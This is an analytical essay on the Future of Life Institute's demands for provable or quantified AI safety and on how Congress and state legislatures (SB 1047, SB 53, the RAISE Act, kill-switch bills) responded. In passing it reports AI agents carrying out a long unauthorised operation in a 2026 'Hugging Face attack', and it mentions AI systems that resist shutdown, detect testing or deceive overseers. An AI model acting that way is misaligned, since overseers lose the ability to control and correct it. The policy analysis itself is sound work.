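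So regulators can roughly check the reactor objective against experience, and each accident has exposed mistakes that they could then correct. Drug and aviation rules improved in the same way. Russell's figure can't be checked like this, and after a permanent loss of control nobody could correct the rules. Supporters see this as a reason to demand evidence in advance. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that missing data should increase caution when the stakes are this high. That is a reasonable argument for delaying a dangerous system, but a company that accepted it would still have no way to prove that its system's risk was as low as one in a hundred million.

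Russell made a more practicable request at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, urging governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", according to NDTV. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set such goals for reactor accidents in 1986, without requiring each plant to prove that it met them. Governments could set them for AI before anyone knows how to calculate the risk, and developers would then at least have to say how far their evidence falls short of showing that they meet them.

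## What the Institute's policy papers ask governments to require

In its texts from 2023 to 2026, FLI asks governments to require different standards of evidence: outside audits, numerical limits on risk, formal verification, and the agreement of scientists and the public. Two of the most detailed proposals, published a month apart, differ on whether AGI would need a mathematical proof.

### "Safe beyond a reasonable doubt"

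The first of these texts, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* of 22 March 2023, called on companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If they refused, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter asked companies and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. These protocols should ensure that any system following them is "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

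The letter would require developers to show that their systems are safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the strict standard that prosecutors must meet in a criminal trial. The phrase has no agreed numerical value. An auditor applying it would also have to vouch for everything a system might do later, whereas a jury considers one past act.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that the letter did not imply a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. MIT Technology Review's *What’s changed since the “pause AI” letter six months ago?* (2023) named Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio among them. No company paused, and by the end of May the Institute's *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023) acknowledged that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

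Three weeks after the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) set out what governments could do whether or not the companies stopped. An accredited auditor would have to certify powerful general-purpose models before release. The developer would need to show that it had taken "appropriate measures" against risk and had disclosed any remaining risks "deemed tolerable". This standard is much weaker than "beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase the brief repeats. The brief also criticised the voluntary American framework for letting organisations "accept" the risks they create for society, although FLI's own scheme would let them accept some risks if they convinced an auditor.

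The brief would also require a risk assessment before anyone gets access to large amounts of computing power, and would make developers of general-purpose AI *strictly liable*, meaning that they pay for harm even if they were not at fault. It applies the reasonable-doubt test to only one legal duty. Lawyers or financial advisers who rely on AI would have to show, beyond a reasonable doubt, that the AI will be as loyal and careful as a human.

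### The first demand for a proof

The Future of Life Institute first included quantitative and provable safety guarantees in its policy proposals in October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit. Its *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023) adapted Anthropic's safety levels and proposed making them legally binding. Level 3 covered systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or whose training took more than $10^{26}$ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs). For these systems, national authorities would have to approve an assessment showing that the risk of major harm stayed "below authorized levels".

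Level 4 covered systems that might lead to AGI or that used more than $10^{27}$ FLOP. A new international agency would certify a formal verification that the model met its specifications, including controllability, alignment with human values and a kill switch that nobody could remove. Until the agency existed, the UN Security Council would have to approve each system, so any permanent member could veto it.

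Few others in the debate were asking for this. FLI compared 17 proposals in a scorecard and found numerical risk limits in only four, including its own. The demand is also hard to reconcile with the research behind it. FLI wanted developers to verify "the model", but Tegmark and Omohundro had just described the insides of language models as too messy to verify easily.

### Aguirre's three properties

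*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets out a much fuller scheme, in which governments prevent AGI and superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than people) and companies build controllable tools instead. Aguirre was FLI's executive director at the time (FLI, *Recommendations for the AI Action Plan* newsletter), but he wrote the essay in his own name and calls it compatible with FLI's official position.

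Aguirre thinks "human-level AI" is too vague a definition of AGI, because AI is already superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. He breaks AGI into three properties:

- **Autonomy**: the system can carry out long tasks or complex actions without much human oversight. Self-driving cars have it, and GPT-4 did not.
- **Generality**: it can do many kinds of task, including ones its developers didn't train it for. GPT-4 had this property, but AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not.
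- **Intelligence**: it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 qualify, but GPT-4 does not.

In his view, a system with one or two of these properties can remain a tool, though two will take serious effort to manage. A system with all three could replace people and escape their control. He admits that the properties are hard to separate, since pushing one very far tends to increase the others. A highly capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous may be especially difficult to build.

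### Limits on computation

Because those properties are fuzzy, Aguirre adds limits on computation, which inspectors can measure. No AI model could use more than $10^{27}$ FLOP in training or run faster than $10^{20}$ FLOP per second. No existing system had used that much computation in training. He estimates that a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips provide roughly $10^{18}$ FLOP per second, so the speed cap corresponds to about 100,000 chips.

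His accounting rules count every computation that could have affected the result. Suppose a company uses $6\times10^{26}$ FLOP to train a model on text written by another model, which took $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP to train. Each is below the cap, but the new model's total is

$$6\times10^{26}+5\times10^{26}=1.1\times10^{27},$$

which is over the cap. Without this rule, companies could get around the limit by training in stages.

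The United States would first ask companies to stop any training run above the cap, and could lift the pause if other countries refused to follow. Later, the chips themselves would enforce the cap. A chip in a large cluster would need regular permission from a remote "governor", and could prove its location by answering a signed message. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose answer arrives within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the sender. A handful of companies make nearly all the relevant chips and the machines that produce them, so Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the cap without spying on everyone else.

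Aguirre calls computation a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Computation also becomes a worse proxy over time. He cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that takes $10^{27}$ FLOP today would take about $6\times10^{25}$ in three years, well below the cap. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or find another way to define what they want to prohibit.

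### Liability while regulators catch up

The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force, and Aguirre doubts there is that much time. He therefore wants legislatures to change liability law first. Building or running a system with all three properties would count as "abnormally dangerous", a category that already covers things like explosives. Each company involved would be strictly liable for all of any resulting harm, and the companies would have to divide that liability among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

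A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability through a *safe harbour*. To qualify, it would have to show that its system is weak, narrow or passive, show that it used at most a tenth of the computation the caps allow, or provide a guarantee, which could be a proof of safety or a risk analysis showing negligible expected harm. Credible estimates would be enough for the computation route. For the other routes, an agency or an auditor accredited by that agency would have to approve the developer's safety case.

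Aguirre hopes that directors who risk prison won't build AGI until they can control it. This deterrent seems plausible for ordinary disasters, but nobody could collect damages after a permanent loss of control, and he accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent harm on that scale. He would also let judges halt dangerous projects, and he wants licensing to follow.

### What each tier requires

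Aguirre's licensing scheme has five risk tiers. The Future of Life Institute had published almost the same scheme as official policy four weeks earlier, in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). Both versions have the same triggers and the same rules before training. Bold type marks where each version requires a bounded risk or formal verification.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment (Aguirre) | Before deployment (FLI) |
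|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use | Safety audit by national authorities |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | **Bounded risk** of major harm, plus independent audits | **Bounded risk** of major harm |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | National authority approves a safety and security plan | **Bounded risk** of major harm, plus specifications such as controllability and a kill switch | **Formal verification** of controllability, a kill switch and other specifications |
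| RT-4 | Above either computation cap | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The important difference is in RT-3, where FLI requires a formal proof, including a proof that the system will never resist being turned off. Aguirre requires a quantitative safety guarantee, which he defines as a probability together with "a reason to believe that number". He hopes proofs will eventually provide that reason and suspects that little else will be strong enough, but his table doesn't require a proof.

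FLI's position had also changed since 2023. Its 2025 policy called for national authorities instead of an international agency, and it no longer listed alignment with human values among the things to verify, although Aguirre still did. Dropping this requirement was sensible, since nobody knows how to write "human values" as a specification. In 2023, FLI would have let a developer exceed $10^{27}$ FLOP if it had a proof, but the 2025 policy would forbid this even with a proof.

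Neither version specifies the "authorized level" of risk, which is the number that matters most. The only numerical precedent FLI offers is for American nuclear plants, which it thinks must show an annual meltdown risk below one in a million. In fact, the objective is 100 times looser, and meeting it isn't a condition for a licence.

### One model through the tiers

Suppose a company builds an AI assistant for chemists. The first version can discuss any subject, but it makes many mistakes and acts only when asked a question. Like GPT-3, it is strong only in generality, so it belongs in RT-1. Under FLI's proposed rules, authorities in each country where it is available would audit it, using testers who attack it both with and without access to its internals.

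The second version knows as much chemistry as an expert but still only answers questions. FLI put o3 in RT-2 for this combination of generality and intelligence. The company would register before training. Before release, it might submit a calculation that the chance of the assistant helping someone kill a hundred people is below one in 10,000 per year. A national authority would decide whether the calculation is sound and whether that risk is low enough. Another country's authority could review the same file and refuse to approve the release.

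People could disagree about which tier applies. Aguirre's definition counts a system as autonomous if someone "can easily" make it perform long tasks, and FLI's definition has no such clause. A customer could write a short program that feeds the assistant's answers back to it and lets it order equipment. The model would probably stay in RT-2 under FLI's definition, but it could move to RT-3 under Aguirre's, even if the company had changed nothing.

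In the third version, the company adds this loop itself, and the assistant runs a robotic laboratory for a week at a time. Both schemes now treat the assistant as AGI. The authority must approve a safety and security plan before training. After training, Aguirre would ask for a safety case that bounds the risk of major harm and covers the list of specifications. FLI would ask for a proof, which nobody can produce for a neural network of this size. Like Tegmark and Omohundro, FLI expects verifiable code to replace the network, so the company might have to submit a different product from the one it trained.

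Both tables require the guarantee only at deployment. Aguirre's main text calls for guarantees "before development" for the most dangerous systems, but his table requires only a plan at that stage. This gap is serious because the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 involved an unreleased model, so a rule that applied only at public release would have come too late. Aguirre also argues for acting early because a company that has paid for a powerful model will be under great pressure to use it, and others will try to steal it.

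The fourth version takes $2\times10^{27}$ FLOP to train and falls under RT-4. The company cannot get it approved with any evidence, however good, because only an international agreement can lift the cap. Aguirre suggests that governments might raise it once developers can offer something like provable safety.

### A moratorium for the Trump administration

On 14 March 2025, nine days after Aguirre's essay, FLI answered the White House's request for ideas about its AI Action Plan. Van Beek (2025), who had advised the Republican senator John Thune for twenty years before becoming FLI's chief government affairs officer, wrote the response, *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*. Its first heading is about protecting the presidency from an out-of-control AI. Van Beek asks for a moratorium on future systems that could escape human control, including systems that can improve or copy themselves,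 and for a ban on AI capable of superhuman persuasion.

He also wants every advanced AI system to have an automatic off-switch. The most capable systems would need a dead-man's switch, which stops the system unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. Developers would test these switches regularly. Five weeks earlier, FLI had asked for a proof that AGI would never resist shutdown. Passing a test is weaker evidence than a proof, since the system may detect that it is being tested.

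The moratorium and off-switch proposals require neither a numerical bound nor a proof. But the moratorium is stricter than the tiers in that no evidence would entitle a developer to an exemption. Van Beek says the moratorium would allow time to build safeguards but does not say which safeguards would be enough to end it.

### Consensus and public consent

The Superintelligence Statement, the Future of Life Institute's most popular text since the pause letter, takes the same approach in a single sentence. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that "it will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The Institute released the statement on 22 October 2025 (*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The signatories included Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, according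 to Bloomberg Government (*Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatures, five from Nobel laureates, in its *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

Public support requires consent, which technical evidence can't supply. If a company proved its superintelligence safe but the public still didn't want it, the prohibition would remain. The Statement doesn't define either condition. Two days before the Statement, FLI published a survey of 2,000 American adults, which SiliconANGLE (2025) connected with the demand for public buy-in. However, a survey in one country can't establish consent to a technology that would affect everyone.

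In March 2026 FLI published the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a longer list of principles. Signatories agree only with the "spirit" of these principles. The declaration repeats the Statement's prohibition, but scientists now have to agree that superintelligence *can* be done safely, rather than that it *will* be. This is easier to satisfy, because someone could believe that a careful developer can do it safely and still expect the actual developers to fail. The change may not have been deliberate. The declaration also requires a way for people to shut powerful systems down promptly, but again doesn't require proof that it will work.

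The Future of Life Institute (2026) published, alongside the declaration, a poll of 1,004 likely American voters in which more than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI. Respondents had to choose between pairs of opposing statements, so the poll shows which direction they prefer but not how much evidence they would want before allowing superintelligence.

FLI's demands became stricter between March 2023 and February 2025, moving from audits to numbers and proofs and then adding a cap. Its later public texts make prohibition the default but set a looser standard of evidence, with no requirement for proof. The most likely reason is that a bishop or a retired general can endorse a ban on superintelligence without having an opinion on formal verification. FLI's allies still want numbers, as Russell's demand of December 2025 showed.

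### Is the demand a ban?

A law that requires a safety guarantee bans the product if nobody can give one. Aguirre largely accepts this for AGI. He says his provisions would "implement and maintain prohibition on full AGI and superintelligence", and he wants to lift the prohibition only once people know how to build such systems safely. FLI is less direct. In its 2025 paper, it cites the bans on human cloning and bioweapons to show that AGI isn't inevitable, then says that governments need only enact safety standards like those in other industries.

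Calling FLI's RT-3 a standard is partly justified. Drug law also keeps every treatment for a disease off the market until a company shows that one works, which gives companies a reason to pay for the research, and few people would call that a ban on medicine. But a drug company knows roughly which trials the FDA will expect, while nobody has written a specification of "controllable" that an AGI developer could try to prove its system meets. Until somebody does, RT-3 is a ban in practice, and it would be clearer to call it one.

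Aguirre defends waiting on the grounds that it would do little harm compared with a mistake, since humanity can build AGI later and almost everyone will still benefit, while a disaster might be permanent. He concedes that cures for some diseases would come later and calls this "a real cost". Whether the delay is justified depends on how likely the disaster is and what narrower tools could achieve in the meantime.

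The objection is more serious one tier down. FLI says that society can have almost all the benefits of AI without AGI, but it put o3, a commercial model, in RT-2. Its developer would therefore have needed a justified bound on the risk of major harm, and experts still don't agree on how to calculate one. FLI says there are "many promising approaches" and cites Dalrymple and colleagues, whose paper is mostly a research programme. A strict regulator would have had to take o3 off the market. A lenient one could have accepted the developer's best guess, which would have reduced the RT-2 requirement to demonstrated safety plus a numerical estimate. The problem has probably since reached a higher tier, because the agents behind the Hugging Face attack carried out a long operation that nobody had authorised. That looks like strong autonomy, so FLI's rules might now require a formal proof for systems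 that companies already run.

### Large firms and open models

Other submissions to the same White House consultation favoured the opposite approach, though not in reply to FLI. Stanford HAI (2025) and two other Stanford centres made promoting open innovation their first priority. The Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) argued that the American economy and national security depend on "permissionless" AI development, which is nearly the reverse of a licensing system.

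Aguirre would not exempt open models, which anyone can download and modify. He wants regulators to assume that users will strip out any safeguard they can remove, so the developer would have to bound the risk of the model without its safeguards. A model in RT-3 would also need a kill switch that nobody can remove. That is hardly possible once other people have the weights, unless the chips enforce it, so in practice RT-3 rules out open release. Van Beek likewise wants no open-source exception to export controls on the most dangerous models, although he would leave most models uncontrolled and have the standards agency NIST set the threshold.

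The effect on competition is harder to predict. If a safety case and its audits cost $20 million, a start-up might have to close, while a company with $20 billion in revenue would barely be affected. Aguirre's safe harbour protects developers who use little computation from strict liability, but the tiers depend on what a system can do, so a small company's model could still fall into RT-2. But the cap on computation would hurt the largest companies most, because only they can afford to exceed it.

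Aguirre and Van Beek both treat concentrated power as a danger in its own right. Van Beek asks for tougher antitrust enforcement, and Aguirre suggests public and non-profit AI developers. Aguirre also argues that some forms of openness in technology have strengthened dominant companies. But his chip controls would create a new centre of power. He notes that by default, the "governor" that grants the chips permission to run would be the company that sells them. He suggests that several governors could share this role, and admits that within a single country the system would look much like nationalising computation. He would still prefer that to a government taking over the most powerful AI.

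## How American legislators received the demand

American lawmakers have heard the case for provable safety since July 2023, mainly from Russell and Tegmark, but have been much more willing to require tests, audits and published safety plans. As of December 2026, no American law required a developer to prove a frontier model safe or to keep its risk below a stated probability, although several bills in Congress would let the government block a dangerous model.

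### Russell before the Senate

Russell testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to the committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he predicted that researchers would eventually build AI that is "provably safe and beneficial", and that governments could then require it. In the meantime, he wanted "real regulation", including a kill switch for any system that copies itself or breaks into other computers.

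In written testimony later published in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) argued that a provider must show that its system meets specified safety criteria before selling it. He added, "If that's not possible, so be it." But he conceded that nobody knows how to write a useful criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. Engineers also can't offer regulators an approved safe design for AI, as they can for nuclear reactors. He therefore proposed a list of forbidden behaviours, but acknowledged that a system could avoid all of them and still do harm.

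Regulators would remove a system from the market if it broke one of these rules. At the hearing, Russell added that it should stay off the market until the company could demonstrate that "it will never do that again". No finite number of tests can establish that, for the reason Kang and Kim give. Taken literally, the recall rule would therefore require a proof after the first violation. Russell accepted that a company might go out of business as a result, and he thought this would give companies a strong incentive to understand their systems or redesign them.

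Russell was most explicit about proof when Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, asked about defences against rogue AI. He said he preferred "mathematical guarantees rather than just best-effort guarantees". He compared this with nuclear power, where he believed the requirement had tightened from one major core accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 million. The American objective for core damage is still one in 10,000 years. He also suggested that computers should run only code that they can prove safe, which is the central idea of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan.

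Blumenthal said he had more questions but would turn to Senator Josh Hawley, who asked where companies make AI chips. Licensing and outside testing got a much warmer reception, but Blumenthal had already listed both in his opening statement, before any witness spoke, so the transcript is poor evidence that Russell persuaded him. He doubted that a pause in AI development would happen, and he wanted rules that someone could enforce, with "a cop on the AI beat". He also wanted people to be able to sue AI companies, because regulators often come to serve the industries they oversee.

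Near the end, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do immediately. Russell chose a new agency and the removal of systems that break the rules. He didn't mention proof, probably because he thought it was far off.

The other two witnesses also asked for action before release. Amodei wanted new models to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before the public could use them. He warned that testers would probably approve a dangerous model at least once, so regulators would also need the power to recall models. He thought regulation would be a rubber stamp without better ways to measure risk.

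Bengio called for licences and told the senators that, by his calculations, good regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100". He gave no starting probability in that answer, so the figure doesn't set an upper limit on the risk. If the risk were 10%, such a reduction would bring it to 0.1%, still 100,000 times the limit Russell proposed in 2025.

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley announced a legislative framework under which an independent oversight body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. The framework did not require a mathematical proof.

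### The closed forums of autumn 2023

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of AI Insight Forums that autumn. Tegmark was one of 23 experts at the 24 October session, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*. The participants published written statements, but the sessions were closed, so there is no public transcript of the senators' replies.

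In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, Tegmark (2023) asked Congress to require independent audits and a licence before anyone deploys a highly capable general-purpose system. The developer would have to prove that the system was suitable, and "if such proof cannot be provided, the system should not be deployed". He opposed licensing superintelligence, which he described as uncontrollable by definition, until people could be "absolutely certain" that they had adequate protocols.

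Tegmark's October statement used the idea of proof in more than one way. The auditors would check that a system posed no "undue risk" and that its expected benefits outweighed its harms, much as the FDA does with drugs. But he ended by calling for systems that are "provably safe and controllable", and six days later FLI asked for formal verification of the most powerful models in its policy paper. A senator who read only the October statement could reasonably have thought that a regulator like the FDA would satisfy Tegmark.

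Tegmark also argued that safety rules protect innovation. He recalled the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, after which the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for more than 30 years. He thought better oversight could have prevented the accident and saved the industry. The argument was shrewd for a forum on innovation, but it supports competent inspection more than mathematical proof.

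Russell came closer to a workable demand for proof in his statement to the forum of 6 December, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023). He called "safe" too general and ill-defined to serve as a legal requirement. He proposed that regulators "at minimum require proofs" that a system will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information or defaming real people. In July he had wanted regulators to withdraw a system after it did something on such a list, but he now wanted the developer to prove beforehand that it never would.

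Some of these prohibitions are much easier to specify than others. Engineers could build a gateway that stops a system from sending its own files to an outside machine and prove, within the limits described earlier, that it works. Classified information is harder, because the developer doesn't have a list of the secrets and a model could paraphrase them. Defamation depends on whether a statement about a person is false, which courts can take months to decide. Nobody could write a program that checks this for every sentence a chatbot might produce, so a law that required all of these proofs would have kept every chatbot off the market.

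Other participants thought senators were worrying about the wrong thing. Ng compared AI with electricity and called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. Omaar (2023) spoke at the same session as Russell for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. She said in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* that the claim that AI developers are playing God was misleading.

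The senators who ran the forums published a roadmap in May 2024. In it, they asked committees to work out when the government should require an evaluation before deployment, and they recommended much more public spending on AI. They didn't require proofs or set a risk threshold.

The industry's position in Washington also hardened. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested licences to the Senate. Two years later, at a hearing on competitiveness, he called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous" for the industry, according to a summary quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*.

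### SB 1047 and the retreat from assurance

California came closer than Congress to placing the burden of proof on developers. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and it initially covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, along with others of similar ability. The bill required developers to decide, before training such a model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, they had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone make a weapon that could cause mass casualties and enabling cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

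The developer had to leave a margin for safety and consider how other people might modify the model. It then had to certify its determination to a new state agency, under penalty of perjury. The determination exempted the developer from having to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and follow a written safety plan. A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train the model if it fulfilled these duties.

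This standard called for a demonstration about a model's capabilities, but it was still hard to meet, because testers who fail to get dangerous help from a model haven't shown that nobody can. The most capable models would probably never have qualified for an exemption, so their developers would have had to follow the safety rules.

Wiener dropped the determination during the summer. The next version asked for "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and in August he changed this to "reasonable care". The new standard depended on what the developer did rather than on how confident anyone could be about the model. If a company runs every test that competent experts recommend and still can't tell whether its model would help a terrorist, it has probably taken reasonable care, but it can't honestly give an assurance. The change moved SB 1047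 towards the ordinary law of negligence and away from FLI's principle that uncertainty should count against release.

The August amendments removed the new agency and the perjury penalty, but the final bill was still stricter than anything a state had enacted. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and send statements of compliance to the Attorney General, who could have sued them.

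Russell and Bengio signed a public letter supporting the bill, with Geoffrey Hinton and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. FLI also supported the bill but was not one of its official sponsors, which were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. The bill's figure of $10^{26}$ had appeared in FLI's policy paper of October 2023, but it more likely came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which used the same figure that month.

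### What the developers objected to

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. Meta and other critics worried about the bill's effect on open models. A developer that publishes its weights can't control what others do with them, so it might be unable to show that it had prevented harm from modified copies. The bill's supporters could answer that this is a reason not to publish weights for the most dangerous models, but developers of open models would still find compliance hardest.

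Anthropic's objections addressed the standard of evidence most directly. In July it asked Wiener to limit enforcement in cases where no harm had yet occurred. It wanted companies to write their own safety plans and face liability if a catastrophe happened, with courts considering the quality of the plan. It argued that the science of AI safety was too immature for detailed rules. After the August amendments adopted some of its suggestions, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have been covered, also supported the bill.

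Anthropic had a point that the science was immature, and Russell had told the Senate something similar, but they drew different conclusions. Russell thought companies should wait if they couldn't show that a system met the criteria. Under Anthropic's approach, a company with a reasonable plan could go ahead, and the public would bear the risk that the plan was wrong.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give people "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems develop. He agreed that the state needed safety protocols and enforceable penalties, and he hardly discussed the standard of evidence. The veto was therefore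 a defeat for FLI and its allies, but it did not reject the idea that developers should have to demonstrate safety. Aguirre blamed lobbying by companies that, in his view, wanted to be accountable to no one.

### Disclosure in California and New York

Newsom asked a group of academics to advise him, and Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The report's influence is documented and probably explains more of the law than FLI's campaign does. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

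California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by severity, as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One of the listed causes is a model evading the control of its developer or user, so California law now recognises a form of loss of control. But a risk threshold also needs a likelihood, and the law lets each company choose the likelihood it will tolerate. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework or making misleading statements about the danger, but it can't refuse permission to release a model.

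New York weakened its RAISE Act in a similar way. The version passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments replaced most of the act, including that prohibition, with duties close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The act takes effect in January 2027.

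In addition to disclosure, Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits, which California had dropped after the veto. If an auditor only confirms that a company has followed its own safety plan, the company still decides how much risk the plan allows.

Two California bills concern those who certify or audit AI systems. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI systems, and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. This resembles Aguirre's safe harbour, except that SB 813 left the standard of evidence to the certifying body. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence and misconduct, but it wouldn't require any developer to commission an audit.

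### A federal test that nobody has to pass

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Government testers would study the likelihood of serious incidents, including loss of control and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people overseeing it. Developers would have to hand over information such as code, training data and model weights on request. A company that deployed a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

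The senators' act would let a developer that cooperated fully with testing release its model even if the testers found it alarming, unless Congress passed another law. The Energy Secretary would use the test results to recommend a permanent system of oversight. The act would therefore produce some of the evidence needed for a numerical standard, but it wouldn't set one.

| Measure | What the developer must show or do | To whom | Limit on the probability of harm |
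|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first draft | Reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, or follow safety rules | New state agency | None |
| SB 1047, as vetoed | Take reasonable care against critical harm; annual audits | Auditor and Attorney General | None |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and risk summaries; report incidents | Public and Office of Emergency Services | None |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | Public and new state office | None |
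| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo annual audits | Auditor | None |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Meet a private body's standard, if it wants certification | Body approved by the Attorney General | None |
| California AB 1405 | Nothing; the duties fall on auditors | Not applicable | None |
| Hawley–Blumenthal Act | Take part in government tests | Department of Energy | None |

A developer might believe that its new model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills hundreds of people. Under the vetoed version of SB 1047, a court might eventually have had to decide whether that risk was unreasonable. SB 53 would let the developer release the model after publishing a summary of its assessment, if its own framework allowed such a risk. The Hawley–Blumenthal Act would let the developer release it after cooperating with the testers. Under FLI's scheme, a national authority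 would compare the estimated risk with a limit set in advance.

The act's sponsors had heard Russell testify in person, which is evidence of access to legislators. But they chose government testing, which Amodei had pressed for more strongly than Russell had at the same hearing.

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi came closer to FLI's language at the hearing recorded in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, he said AI "should not be released until we know it's safe" and announced an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be "aligned with human values". In 2023, FLI had listed alignment with human values among the things to verify, but the phrase is common in AI research, and nothing in Krishnamoorthi's remarks connects the bill with FLI.

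### Congress after the Hugging Face attack

FLI had better access to Congress in 2026, chiefly through Senator Bernie Sanders. Tegmark spoke at a public panel Sanders convened at the Capitol in April. He put the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI at "likely to be a lot higher than 20%", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Like Russell in 2023, he complained that the government regulates sandwiches more closely than AI.

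Sanders also invited Tegmark to brief senators on 16 September with Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The briefing was private and open to both parties (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*), so the public can't know how the senators responded. Afterwards, Tegmark called for an "FDA for AI" in an interview with Cirrone (2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). Such approval would require companies to satisfy a reviewer, a much weaker standard than the physical impossibility of harm he had asked for in 2023.

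By then members of Congress had proposed several bills, many of them in response to the attack. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

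The bill would not have covered the attack that prompted it. It applies to systems that companies offer to others, but OpenAI's agents were built on an unreleased model. It also excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, and the attack began in an internal evaluation. Russell's 2023 proposal for a kill switch had no such exception.

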